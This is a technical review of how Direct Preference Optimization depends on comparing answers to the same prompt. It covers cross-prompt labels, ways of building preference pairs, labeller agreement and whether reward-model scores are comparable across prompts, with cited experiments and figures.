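The condition requires RLHF's optimal policy to make the chosen response more probable than the rejected one. Suppose the reference model makes the rejected response 20 times as probable as the chosen one, the chosen response's reward is higher by 1, and $\beta=1$. The optimal policy reduces the ratio from 20 to about 7.4, so the rejected response is still more probable and the condition fails.

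The "if" half agrees with the original derivation, but the "only if" half doesn't hold when labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. In the example, labellers prefer the better response 73% of the time. At RLHF's optimal policy, DPO also predicts 73%, so no other policy has a lower expected loss. The proof finds a policy with a lower loss only because it leaves out the 27% of labels that favour the worse response. That step would work equally well if the condition held, so it can't show that the condition matters.

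The paper also warns that if the reference model gives a bad response a much higher probability than a good one, the optimal policy may still rank the bad one higher. DPO's loss can then fall while the policy still gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. Yang and colleagues add a margin to the loss to prevent this. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, their method won 32.6% of comparisons on the Arena-Hard benchmark, against 28.9% for DPO.

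The restriction to a single prompt still applies, because both responses in the condition answer the same prompt. To extend their results from pairs to whole policies, Yang and colleagues assume that the comparisons for each prompt form a connected graph. This assumption requires no links between prompts, which is consistent with Lemma 2.

### What cross-prompt labels can add

Cross-prompt labels can still be useful even though the policy doesn't depend on the level, because they can also carry information about answers to the same prompt. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be two answers to prompt A, and $b_1$ an answer to prompt B. If $a_1$ is better than $b_1$, and $b_1$ is better than $a_2$, then $a_1$ is better than $a_2$, so the policy should favour $a_1$ even though no labeller has compared the two directly.

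The prompt terms cancel along this chain. With $d=\beta\log Z(A)-\beta\log Z(B)$, the two reward gaps add up to

$$\big[\hat r(a_1)-\hat r(b_1)+d\big]+\big[\hat r(b_1)-\hat r(a_2)-d\big]=\hat r(a_1)-\hat r(a_2)$$

A method that treated $d$ as an unknown could therefore learn about A's answers without knowing either prompt's level. DPO can't do this as it stands, because it leaves $d$ out of each comparison separately.

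A chain works only if labellers judge both prompts' answers on a common scale, and it usually needs more labels than a direct comparison. When all three answers are close in quality, estimating the gap between $a_1$ and $a_2$ through $b_1$ takes about four times as many labels as comparing them directly, because each link needs its own labels and the errors of the two links add up.

The chain has an advantage when the gap is wide. If $a_1$ is 6 points better than $a_2$, labellers will prefer it 99.8% of the time, so their labels reveal little about the size of the gap. With $b_1$ halfway between them, the chain needs about a fifth as many labels as a direct comparison. Another answer to A, if there is one of intermediate quality, would work as well as $b_1$.

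When $b_1$ is better than both answers to A, the order alone doesn't show which of them is better, but how often $b_1$ beats each one can. If $b_1$ beats one 88% of the time and the other 98% of the time, the first is probably better.

### Uses that depend on the level

Some uses of rewards require comparisons across prompts. A developer might want to know whether a model is worse at writing poems than at writing code. If the reward model learned only from within-prompt pairs, the developer can't tell from an average reward of 2 on poems and 4 on code, because adding 3 to every poem's score would fit the labels equally well.

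The level also matters when developers combine several reward models, even for a single prompt. One cautious method is to use the lowest score any model gives a response. Suppose one model gives two answers scores of 2 and 0, and another gives them 100 and 101. The lowest score always comes from the first model, so the second has no influence. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) concludes that the minimum and the median are meaningless if the models' rewards are shifted by different constants. Its remedy is a small training penalty that pushes the two rewards in each pair to add up to zero. This puts the models on a common scale, but it doesn't recover the true level.

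Filtering training data by score is the best-studied case. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, had six reward models each pick the best 30% of all the responses to the 378 HelpSteer prompts. Human raters had scored the responses for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The selected responses averaged between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski then adjusted each score by subtracting the average score of 12 other responses to the same prompt. This left every within-prompt ranking unchanged, but it replaced 23% to 50% of the selected responses, and average helpfulness fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

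Three of the six models had learned only from pairwise preferences, yet their original scores contained useful information about levels, probably because the models compute scores from features shared across prompts. A model that learns from within-prompt pairs that factual errors are bad will also give low scores to every answer to a prompt if they all contain errors. But this extrapolation isn't tested against the labels, and it can be wrong. In a second data set, HelpSteer2, differences between prompts accounted for almost none of the variation in human ratings but 34% to 64% of the variation in the models' scores.

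A further experiment shows that accuracy within prompts is a poor guide to this ability. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models on HelpSteer ratings, with and without a loss term that matched each prompt's average score to its average rating. Among the larger models (1.7 billion parameters), those trained without the term ranked answers to the same prompt slightly better (76.1% accuracy against 75.3%), but the responses they selected across prompts had ratings 0.12 points lower.

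DPO's implicit reward is probably a poor filter for the same reason. It subtracts the prompt term, which approaches the reference model's average reward as $\beta$ grows, so it resembles the adjusted scores that selected worse responses. The *Poolwise* experiments didn't test implicit rewards. They also didn't establish how much a better filter improves the fine-tuned model. A preliminary test found no difference between models fine-tuned on data selected with the original scores and those fine-tuned on data selected with the adjusted scores.

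## What does the restriction cost when preference data are collected?

Comparisons between responses to the same prompt can provide all the information needed to train DPO's policy, but each prompt needs at least two responses and a judgement of which is better. Developers therefore can't directly use the ratings that chatbot users leave on single responses, and they learn nothing from a prompt whose responses turn out to be equally good.

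### Single ratings and ties

A chatbot usually gives one answer to a question, and the user may click thumbs up or thumbs down. Suppose a log contains a thumbs-up for an answer about the sky and a thumbs-down for a list of career ideas. Pairing them makes a cross-prompt comparison, for which DPO's loss is wrong. To get a valid pair, the developer has to generate a second answer about the sky and have it judged against the first, because the original thumbs-up doesn't show which of the two is better. Some other training methods can use single ratings directly.

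A log can supply pairs if the same prompt occurs more than once. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, describes this for an agent that operates web pages. A checker marks each of the agent's steps as a pass or a fail, so setting a priority field to "Low" when the goal was "High" is a fail. To build a pair, the developer looks for two attempts that reached the same page with the same goal, where the next step passed in one attempt and failed in the other. The screenshot, the page's structure and the goal make up the shared prompt. If no other attempt reached the page where a step failed, that step can't be paired, and DPO can't use it.

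Ties are the other source of waste. A preference row needs a winner, so when two answers are equally good or equally bad, the developer has to drop the prompt or choose a winner at random. Random labels don't improve the policy. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive the policy that minimises DPO's loss when the chosen and rejected responses are independent of each other:

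$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the distributions of chosen and rejected responses to the prompt. If a coin flip decides which response wins, the two distributions are the same, their ratio is 1, and the best policy is the reference model.

Ties are common when answers are graded only as right or wrong. If a model solves a maths problem 90% of the time, two attempts will include one success and one failure only 18% of the time. With four attempts, the chance of at least one of each rises to 34%. Easy and very hard problems therefore take many samples to produce a preference pair.

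### Two hundred million possible pairs

A dataset of 10,000 prompts with two responses each contains 10,000 within-prompt pairs. Any two of the 20,000 responses could in principle form a pair, which makes $20{,}000\times19{,}999/2=199{,}990{,}000$ possible pairs, and DPO's restriction excludes 99.995% of them.

The loss of information is much smaller than that. Each response has one reward, so there are 20,000 unknown numbers. Comparisons measure only differences between rewards, which leaves 19,999 independent gaps. Of these, 10,000 are gaps between two answers to the same prompt, and 9,999 are differences in level between prompts. The optimal policy doesn't depend on the levels, so the within-prompt pairs already cover every gap between these responses that affects it. For the policy, the other 199,980,000 pairs can only help measure the same gaps more precisely, through chains of comparisons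 that pass through other prompts.

More precision would be useful, but it takes more labels. At ten seconds per comparison, one person could label the within-prompt pairs in 28 hours, but labelling all 200 million possible pairs would take 63 years without a break. Rating each response once and working out the pairs from the ratings would take less time, but the pairs would contain no more information than the 20,000 ratings. A single mistaken rating could also distort up to 19,999 pairs.

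Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, give a more exact account of what a set of comparisons is worth. They assume that labels are expensive and responses cheap, so a developer generates many responses and pays for labels on only some of the within-prompt pairs. With $n$ labels, and under conditions that hold only approximately for real language models, the DPO policy's shortfall on the RLHF objective $J$ satisfies

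$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi_n)\;\le\;\frac{C}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma_D^{\dagger}\big)$$

where $C$ is a constant. The matrix $\Sigma_D$ records how strongly the chosen comparisons respond to a change of the model's parameters in each direction, and $\Sigma_D^{\dagger}$ is its inverse over the directions that within-prompt comparisons can detect. The matrix $I$ records how much a change in each direction alters the policy. The bound is large if some direction matters to the policy but hardly affects any of the comparisons. A lower bound of the same form applies to every other way of learning from those labels.

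The number of labels the developer buys and the variety of the comparisons matter, but the number of possible pairs doesn't appear in the formula. If all the responses to a prompt are near-duplicates, even many comparisons between them won't help much.

Han and colleagues used the formula to select pairs. In a simulation with 200 prompts and 16 responses to each, the shortfall was 4% to 44% smaller with their method than with one earlier method, and 58% to 61% smaller than with another. They also selected 80,400 pairs from a pool of 160,800 real pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. With GPT-4.1 as judge, a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on the selected pairs did better than one trained on an arbitrary 80,400.

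### When there is no prompt

Protein language models can be trained without the restriction. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and these models assign probabilities to such chains as ordinary language models do to text. *g-DPO* (Ferragu, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) trains them on laboratory measurements, such as how well variants of a protein withstand heat. The model receives no prompt, so there is only one partition function. It cancels in every comparison, so any two measured sequences can form a valid pair.

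There are now so many pairs that training on all of them takes too long. One of the data sets contains 462 variants of an antibody fragment, which form 106,491 pairs. A larger set for the same fragment has 1,833 variants, about four times as many, and they form 1,679,028 pairs, about sixteen times as many.

Ferragu and colleagues cluster variants with mutations at similar positions and compare only variants within a cluster. This saves computation because variants in a cluster differ at few positions, so the program can hide those positions and estimate the probabilities of several variants in one pass through the model. Training converged 1.7 to 5.4 times faster than with ordinary DPO, and the designed proteins were statistically indistinguishable from those of ordinary DPO, including in laboratory tests of two proteins.

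The clusters partly serve the purpose that a shared prompt serves for text. Two variants that differ by many mutations may differ greatly in quality, but comparing them doesn't show which mutation was responsible. Ferragu and colleagues argue that close comparisons are more informative for this reason. In their tests, removing distant pairs left performance unchanged up to a point and then reduced it, so many of those pairs were redundant, but the tests didn't show that the remaining pairs were better.

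### How developers make pairs

For text, developers usually create the pairs deliberately. They sample several responses to each prompt, often from the model they are about to train, score them with a reward model or a language model acting as judge, and keep two as the pair.

Many of the generated responses go unused. For two Cantonese models, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CantoneseLLM v2*, sampled four responses to each of 60,850 prompts and had Gemini 3.5 Flash judge them. They kept a pair only if the two combined scores differed by at least 1, the chosen response reasoned in Cantonese, and its final answer was longer. This left 12,204 pairs for the smaller model and 14,679 for the larger one. For the smaller model, about four in five prompts yielded no usable pair, and only a tenth of the 243,400 responses ended up in the training data.

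The models were instructed to answer the benchmark's multiple-choice questions with a single letter, but the share of single-letter answers fell from 70% before DPO to 10% after it. Cheng and colleagues attribute the drop to the filter's rule that the chosen answer had to be longer.

In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) took 20,000 prompts in each of seven languages and generated 64 responses per prompt, or 1.28 million per language. With one pair per prompt, training uses 2 of every 64 responses.

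Data sets that rely on annotators are smaller, and they get more training pairs from each response. The data set in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) has 2,243 prompts and at least 7,500 responses. Most prompts have one accepted response and two or three rejected ones. The accepted response can be paired with each rejected one, so a few judgements yield several pairs.

The need for two responses is therefore a minor problem if a developer can generate extra responses and have a model judge them, but a serious one if the judgements have to come from experts or from real users, who see only one answer.

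### Which two responses?

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Finding the Sweet Spot* that pairing the best response to a prompt with the worst doesn't make good use of a large sample. As they increased the number of responses per prompt from 5 to 200, models trained on these pairs did not improve steadily, and some got worse.

They then marked seven points on each prompt's distribution of scores: the minimum, the maximum, the mean, and the points one and two standard deviations on either side of the mean. They trained four models on each of the 21 possible kinds of pair, which gave 84 policies. In most cases, the best pairs had a chosen response two standard deviations above the mean and a rejected response two below it. Trained on these pairs, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a length-corrected win rate of 48.2% on AlpacaEval 2, about 3 percentage points higher than with the usual method. The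 win rate was only 34.6% when the rejected response was instead one standard deviation above the mean, and so nearly as good as the chosen one.

Training on pairs of the best and worst responses produced the lowest loss but not the best models, which Xiao and colleagues interpret as a sign of overfitting. The worst of 200 responses is probably a rare failure that is easy to tell from a good answer. They recommend pairing the best of all the responses with the worst of five random ones. For normally distributed scores, the worst of five is on average only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, so exactly where the rejected response falls in the distribution is probably not critical.

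Pan and colleagues found in experiments that better chosen responses consistently improved the model, while changing the quality of the rejected ones made little difference. One reason, according to their formula, is that two sets of rejected responses lead to similar policies if they differ only in responses that are rarely chosen anyway. But the rejected response can still matter, since the results of Xiao and colleagues indicate that the model has little to learn when it is too close to the chosen one.

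Developers can avoid scoring responses by sampling the chosen one from a large model and the rejected one from a small model. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) tested this with a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. Training on responses from many models, ranked by a judge, raised its average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, whereas training on responses from one large and one small model lowered it by 0.1 points, averaged over several such model pairings.

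But the two models also differ in style. Suppose the large model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the small one in 30%. Someone who always picked the answer with bullet points, and guessed when both or neither had them, would identify the chosen response 75% of the time. DPO can learn that shortcut instead of learning what makes an answer good. Using the same prompt for both responses doesn't remove differences in style between the models. Curci and colleagues found that using more models, even without a judge, partly solved the problem.

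Sometimes none of the responses is any good because the prompt is vague or incomplete. Lee, Lee and Chang (2026), in *Instruction Quality Matters*, had GPT-4o rewrite such prompts and then sampled both responses again, so each pair still shared a prompt. For Llama-3-8B trained with DPO, this raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 11.9% to 18.8%. Filtering examples by reward score instead of rewriting prompts lowered it to 9.0%. However, human evaluators found that only 88.4% of the new prompts kept the original intent, so the rewriting changed some of the tasks.

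### More pairs per prompt, or more prompts?

The number of possible pairs also grows quickly with the number of responses to a prompt. Zhang and colleagues' data have 64 responses per prompt, which could form 2,016 pairs, but there are only 63 independent gaps between the responses. Extra pairs from the same responses repeat much of the information in the others.

Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, built small data sets that show this. They trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to continue Shakespeare's sonnets from the first three lines. In each pair, the chosen response was Shakespeare's continuation and the rejected one came from the model. One data set had a single pair for each of 65 sonnets, and another had five pairs for each, 325 in all.

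All five pairs for a sonnet had the same chosen response, so the larger data set contained more bad continuations but no new good ones. If the chosen response matters most, as Pan and colleagues found, the extra pairs should add little.

Feng and Yang also trained GPT-2 to recognise whether two questions mean the same thing. In about 15 minutes of training, two passes through 283,000 examples gave an accuracy of 86.8%, and ten passes through a tenth as many gave 83.3%. This is only indirect evidence for adding prompts, because the test compared new examples with repeated ones rather than more prompts with more pairs per prompt. The main argument for adding prompts is the arithmetic one that a new prompt with two responses always adds a new gap, whereas a new pair of old responses may not.

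### Borrowing a response from another prompt

DPO's loss depends on a response's probability given the prompt, regardless of where the response came from. A developer can therefore use the list of career ideas as the rejected answer to "What color is the sky?" and compute its probability given that question under both models. Both implicit rewards are then for the same prompt, so the prompt term cancels and the pair is valid.

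The label must also refer to the new prompt. The list may be an excellent answer to the question about careers, but it is useless as an answer to the question about the sky. The label therefore doesn't show whether the sky answer answered its own question better than the list answered the careers question, so borrowing a response discards that cross-prompt judgement.

In this way, a developer could pair every thumbs-up response in a log with a rejected response without generating anything. A thumbs-down response is harder to use because it needs to be paired with a good answer to the same question, and responses to other questions rarely answer it well. Even the thumbs-up pairs would probably teach the model little. They would train it to stay on the subject, which it already does, and their rejected responses are even more extreme than the worst-of-200 responses that gave Xiao and colleagues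 poor results.

Borrowing is more useful when the two prompts ask for nearly the same thing. To train Bilibili's small Index-1.9B models to refuse unsafe requests, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, made the model refuse by using a system prompt, an instruction placed before the user's text. They used the refusal as the chosen response and the model's ordinary answer as the rejected one. They had also tried refusals written by people, but the model assigned that wording a low probability, and training on it led to excessive refusals and the loss of other abilities.

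A borrowed response still needs a new preference judgement. Cheng and colleagues generated half of their Cantonese responses with an added instruction to be extremely detailed, expecting these to be better. For the smaller model, the judge preferred the plain version on 54.2% of prompts and the detailed version on 19.9%, with ties on 25.9%. If they had simply labelled the detailed version as better, 73% of the labels on untied prompts would have been wrong.

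### Changing the language of the shared prompt

Zhang and colleagues ran an experiment that separates having a shared prompt from having the right one. Their multilingual data allowed a pair to combine responses in two languages, say a German answer and a French answer to translations of the same question. Only one version of the question can serve as the prompt. They tried the version in the chosen response's language, a version in a random language, and the version in the rejected response's language. The table gives the change in the average benchmark score of EuroLLM-9B, a 9-billion-parameter European model:

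| Test language | Chosen response's language | Random language | Rejected response's language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | +1.1 | −0.2 | −1.4 |
| German | +1.2 | −0.6 | −1.1 |
| English | +0.3 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Spanish | +0.9 | −0.6 | −2.0 |
| French | +0.8 | −2.5 | −4.7 |
| Italian | −1.3 | +3.6 | +7.3 |
| Dutch | 0.0 | −2.6 | −2.8 |

The prompt term cancels in all three versions because the loss scores both responses given the same text. The differences therefore come from what the model learns from the pair, not from a missing partition function. If the prompt and the chosen answer are both in German, the model learns to reply in the user's language, but if the prompt is in French, it learns from the same pair to answer a French question in German.

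A shared prompt therefore makes the loss valid but doesn't guarantee that the label is correct. The reward model had scored each answer with the question in the same language as the answer, and that score may not hold when the question is in another language. Italian is a large exception to the pattern. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the small number of Italian test sets and the high variance between them, which is also a reason not to rely on the smaller differences in the other rows.

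### What a shared prompt makes easier

The restriction has benefits too. A shared prompt controls for difficulty, and the judge only has to compare answers to the same question. If a reward model gives every Danish answer two points less than an equally good English one, this doesn't change how it ranks Danish answers to a Danish question. Zhang and colleagues therefore expected a reward model trained only on English preferences to work in other languages. It did, but the test was not hard, because the average scores of EuroLLM-9B's responses differed between languages by at most 0.9 points, against a spread of about 6 within each language.

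A shared prompt also saves computation. Training programs usually process the prompt twice, once with each response. *Preference Packing* (Cho, 2026) puts the prompt in the sequence once, followed by both responses. A mask stops each response from attending to the other, and position numbers for each response start right after the prompt, so the results are the same as when the prompt is processed twice. A cross-prompt pair can't save computation this way because its two prompts are different.

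On three public data sets, packing cut training time by 20% to 22% with the same number of examples per batch. It also used less memory, and filling the freed memory with larger batches would cut training time by 37% to 49% in total. For a model with 72 billion parameters, packing made training 1.53 times as fast. Grouping examples of similar length made it 2.62 times as fast alone and 3.22 times as fast with packing.

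The saving depends on the prompt being long. By Cho's estimate, packing two responses reduces the cost of attention, the step in which each token draws on earlier ones, only if

$$\ell_{\text{prompt}}+\ell_1+\ell_2<\sqrt2\,\big(\ell_{\text{prompt}}+\max(\ell_1,\ell_2)\big)$$

where $\ell$ stands for length in tokens. A 1,000-token prompt with two 300-token answers meets the condition, and attention costs 24% less. With a 100-token prompt and two 1,000-token answers, it costs 82% more. Models that write out long reasoning before they answer usually fall into that range, so for them the shared prompt saves little or nothing.

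## Are comparisons between answers to different prompts reliable and useful?

People can compare answers to different prompts, and they agree with each other almost as often as when the prompt is the same. In simulations, reward models trained on such comparisons also do better than those trained on within-prompt comparisons. But the labels in those simulations came from other reward models, which may be better than people at comparing answers to different prompts.

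### How often people agree

In *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024) asked online workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to make within-prompt and cross-prompt comparisons. They used a data set of summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR) and one of answers to everyday requests (Anthropic-Helpful). For the within-prompt comparisons, workers compared the two responses to each prompt. For the cross-prompt comparisons, the researchers picked one response to each prompt at random and paired it with a response to another prompt from the same data set.

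Workers judged whether response A answered prompt A better than response B answered prompt B, considering whether each response was helpful, natural and accurate. They could also call the two equally good or bad. Two people judged each of 2,000 comparisons. GPT-3.5 Turbo judged about 50,000, each twice, with the order reversed the second time. If it changed its choice, the result counted as a tie.

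| Data set | Comparison | Agreement between people | Agreement between people and GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | Within-prompt | 69% | 63% |
| TL;DR | Cross-prompt | 62% | 60% |
| Anthropic-Helpful | Within-prompt | 70.1% | 72% |
| Anthropic-Helpful | Cross-prompt | 68.8% | 71% |

The paper reports that average agreement between people is 69.5% within prompts and 68% across them. The first figure matches the table, but the table's two across-prompt figures, 62% and 68.8%, average 65.4%. This makes the gap about 4 points, not 1.5. Bansal and colleagues' 2025 conference version repeats the mistake.

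Most of the drop comes from the summaries. If the 2,000 comparisons were split equally between the four conditions, the 7-point drop on TL;DR is about 2.3 times its standard error, so it is probably real. The 1.3-point drop on Anthropic-Helpful could easily be chance. The summaries may have been harder to compare because the annotator has to read both posts.

Within-prompt judgements are not very consistent either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 of their own within-prompt judgements after three days and preferred the same response only 68.0% of the time. That study was about how assistants use what they remember of a user, so its figure isn't directly comparable with the 62% to 69% agreement between different people, but it suggests that this agreement is not unusually low.

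Agreement doesn't prove that the labels are right, because two workers may both favour answers to easy questions. The study also compared only responses to the same kind of task, such as two Reddit summaries. Bansal and colleagues expect trouble when the prompts are very different, for example when one asks how to cook fried rice and the other how to steal a neighbour's wifi. Labellers might then judge how helpful or harmful the responses are instead of how well each one handles its prompt. The researchers suggest considering how similar the prompts are when choosing what to compare.

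### Two rejected answers

Cross-prompt comparisons can separate answers that have the same within-prompt label. In one of Bansal and colleagues' examples, a user says that a dog without fleas keeps scratching. A response that suggests the dog's skin is dry and recommends a bath lost to one that recommends seeing a vet. Another user asks for chili recipes, and a response that says it has no experience in cooking lost to one that asks what kind of chili the user wants.

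DPO would treat both losing responses as "rejected". An annotator who compared them preferred the one about the dog because it at least answered the question. Across all comparisons between responses that had both won or both lost within their own prompts, the annotators (people and GPT-3.5 Turbo) chose a winner 71% of the time and called the other 29% ties.

When annotators compared a response that had won within its prompt with one that had lost within its own, they preferred the earlier winner in only 52% of cases, preferred the earlier loser in 19%, and called 28% ties. Bansal and colleagues conclude that people's preferences depend on the context of the comparison.

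A simpler explanation is that a response can win simply because its competitor is worse. Suppose judgements are perfect and all four responses, two for each prompt, come from the same distribution of quality. The loser on one prompt then beats the winner on the other only if both responses to the first prompt are better than both responses to the second, which happens 17% of the time. In the study, the earlier loser won 27% of the comparisons that had a winner. Labelling errors and differences in average response quality between prompts could easily account for the gap.

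### Why wider gaps should mean fewer errors

Labellers make fewer mistakes when one response is clearly better. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its models only on "much better" judgements because the "slightly better" ones were too inconsistent. Sun and colleagues base their case for cross-prompt comparisons on this pattern. They assume that a labeller identifies the better response with probability $\xi(\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the size of the gap between the two rewards and $\xi$ rises with $\Delta$ from a minimum of one half. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case $\xi(\Delta)=\sigma(\Delta)$.

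Their Proposition 10 states that the average gap is at least as wide across prompts as within them, provided that the rewards for each prompt follow a normal distribution:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big|r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big|\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\,\big|r(x_1,y_1)-r(x_2,y_2)\big|$$

Suppose that rewards have a standard deviation of 1 within each prompt, and that the prompts' average rewards also have a standard deviation of 1. The difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt has a variance of $1+1=2$, which gives an average gap of 1.13. If the responses are to different prompts, the difference also includes the gap between the prompts' average rewards, so its variance is 4 and the average gap is 1.60.

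Theorem 11 extends the result from gaps to labels, showing that cross-prompt labels are on average at least as accurate as within-prompt labels under certain conditions. The rewards for each prompt must have a distribution with a single symmetric peak, and the distributions for different prompts may differ only in centre and spread. The function $\xi$ must also be concave, so that each further increase in the gap helps the labeller less.

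The proof has two parts. First, a difference in level between prompts shifts the centre of the distribution of reward differences away from zero, so near-ties are rarer. Second, if some prompts have a wider spread of rewards than others, mixing prompts increases average accuracy even when all the levels are the same. Mixing has no advantage if every prompt has the same level and spread.

In the example, a labeller who follows the Bradley-Terry model is right about 72.5% of the time within prompts and 77.8% across them. (Sun and colleagues give 67.5% for the within-prompt case, but their own formula for the distribution gives 72.5%.)

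The theorem assumes that a gap of a given size is equally easy to see in both kinds of comparison. In the example, two independent labellers should agree on 64% of within-prompt comparisons and 70% of cross-prompt ones, but workers on Mechanical Turk agreed less often across prompts, which gives some reason to doubt the assumption. Either the prompts in those data sets hardly differ in level, or judging across prompts is harder. The accuracy advantage of cross-prompt comparisons in the example is also easily lost, since it disappears if labellers are 29% less sensitive to a gap when the prompts differ.

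### Experiments with simulated labellers

Sun and colleagues then tested the idea on prompts from two data sets, Anthropic-Helpful and Anthropic-Harmless, each with more than 40,000 training prompts. They generated responses with six models: Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B, and a version of each that they had fine-tuned on answers from GPT-4.

An existing reward model, called the golden reward model, replaced the labellers. It scored two random responses to each prompt. Within-prompt comparisons used these two responses, while cross-prompt comparisons used responses picked at random from the whole data set. The higher-scoring response was chosen with probability $\sigma(\Delta)$ to imitate human error.

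Sun and colleagues trained small reward models on 40,000 such labels. Each model's input was an embedding, a list of numbers with which Gemma 2B represents a prompt and its response. In a procedure called best-of-500, they then generated 500 responses to each of about 2,300 test prompts per data set, had the reward model choose the best one for each prompt, and looked up the golden model's score for that choice.

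Reward models trained on cross-prompt labels chose better responses across both data sets, the six models and three types of reward model. Sun and colleagues describe the improvement as substantial, but they present the results in charts without exact figures.

Two of the three types were classifiers, which treat each response separately and learn to predict whether it won its comparison. The earlier example with prompts A and B shows why comparisons across prompts should help them. A's answers have rewards of 2 and 0, and B's have 5 and 4. In within-prompt comparisons, A's better answer wins 88% of the time and B's worse answer wins 27%, so a classifier would learn to score A's better answer higher, even though its reward is 2 and the other's is 4. Against random answers to the other prompt, A's better answer wins 8% of the time and B's worse answer wins 93%.

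Two further conditions tested whether the gap between responses to the same prompt explains the benefit of cross-prompt comparison. The golden model ranked ten responses to each prompt. The training data contained only the fifth- and sixth-ranked responses in the "similar" condition, and only the best and worst in the "diverse" condition. With similar responses, within-prompt comparisons often produced reward models that were of little use, and cross-prompt comparisons of the same responses worked much better. With diverse responses, cross-prompt comparison helped little but did no evident harm. Across all conditions, the benefit was largest where the within-prompt gaps were smallest.

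Developers can't select similar or diverse pairs without already having a reward model, so random pairs are the realistic case. Sun and colleagues report that random pairs had reward gaps about as narrow as those of similar pairs, and infer that developers will often face a lack of diversity. This is hard to reconcile with normally distributed rewards, which would give random pairs much wider gaps than similar ones and make them much more informative. With ten responses, the average gap would be 0.25 standard deviations between the middle two, 1.13 between a random pair, and 3.08 between the best and the worst.

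### Choosing which pairs to label

More accurate labels are not always more informative. Sun and colleagues' error bound for reward models gets worse as the probability of preferring one response approaches 0% or 100%, and they recommend comparing responses that are relatively close in reward. In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) point out that we learn little about how good either player is from a chess match between a world champion and a beginner.

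They studied active learning, in which a program chooses the pairs that people should label next. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features. The information that a set of comparisons provides about the weights is

$$\mathcal{I}=\sum_i d_i d_i^{\top}\,p_i(1-p_i)$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two responses' features and $p_i$ is the probability that the first one wins. The factor $p_i(1-p_i)$ is largest when the outcome is a coin flip. At a gap of 6 points it is only a hundredth of that maximum. But two responses with the same features also provide no information, because $d_i$ is zero. The ideal pair differs in many ways and still has an uncertain winner. With a single feature, a label is most informative when the gap is about 2.4, so that the better response wins 92% of the time.

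In each round, the program drew 500 prompts with ten responses each, which form 22,500 within-prompt pairs and about 12.5 million cross-prompt pairs. The program sampled 20,000 candidate pairs of one kind or the other and chose 125 to 1,000 of them for labelling. A golden reward model labelled them, and the program then retrained its own reward model. Shen and colleagues tested eight ways of choosing pairs, with three language models and the same two data sets.

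In most cases, cross-prompt pairs gave better reward models for the same number of labels, whichever method selected the pairs. Maximising the determinant of $\mathcal{I}$ worked best overall, but entropy sampling, which selects the pairs whose outcome is most uncertain under the current model, gained the most from cross-prompt pairs.

This result suggests that cross-prompt comparisons also help for some reason besides wide reward gaps, because entropy sampling selects pairs with narrow ones. Two answers to the same question with nearly equal predicted rewards are often near-duplicates, so $d_i$ is small, but answers to different questions can have equal rewards and still differ greatly in content. Shen and colleagues don't test this explanation, but it fits their formula.

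### Are a reward model's scores comparable across prompts?

Using reward models as labellers makes these experiments cheap and repeatable, but it assumes that every response has a reward on one common scale and that labellers detect a gap in reward equally well whether or not the prompts are the same. These are the two assumptions that most need testing, and both may be false for human labellers.

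Even reward models may not score responses to different prompts on a common scale. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes how these models normally learn from pairs of responses to the same prompt, which don't determine how high the scores for each prompt should be overall. If the golden models learned this way, the overall level of their scores for each prompt was never checked against labels.

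Reward models can also exaggerate the differences between prompts, as *Poolwise* found on HelpSteer2. A simulated labeller that did this would produce wider cross-prompt gaps than people perceive, and therefore more accurate labels than people could give.

A reward model may also score a response partly without regard to its prompt. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (2025) separates rewards into a part that depends only on the response and a part that depends on both the prompt and the response. If the first part is large, perhaps because the golden model gives higher rewards to polite responses, cross-prompt labels will be consistent and easy to learn, but they will contain much less information about whether a response answers its question.

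Shen and colleagues argue that changing one word of a prompt without changing its meaning shouldn't affect which answers are good, so answers to the two versions are comparable. But they acknowledge part of the problem, which is that rewards might change abruptly from one prompt to another. A reward function learned on some prompts would then be little help on others.

The experiments therefore show that cross-prompt labels are efficient for recovering a reward function when one exists and the labellers apply it consistently. Studies like Bansal and colleagues' test how consistently people do this, and the results so far show moderate consistency on similar tasks.

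### Does the reward model learn quality or difficulty?

Half of the variance in the example's cross-prompt gaps comes from the prompts' levels, which don't affect the optimal policy. Theorem 11 counts a label as correct if it favours the response with the higher reward, even if that reward is higher only because the prompt was easy.

For training a policy, it matters less whether a label is correct than whether it favours the response that is better relative to the average for its own prompt. In the example, about 68% of cross-prompt labels do, compared with 72.5% of within-prompt labels. Cross-prompt labels are therefore noisier by this measure, even though more of them are correct.

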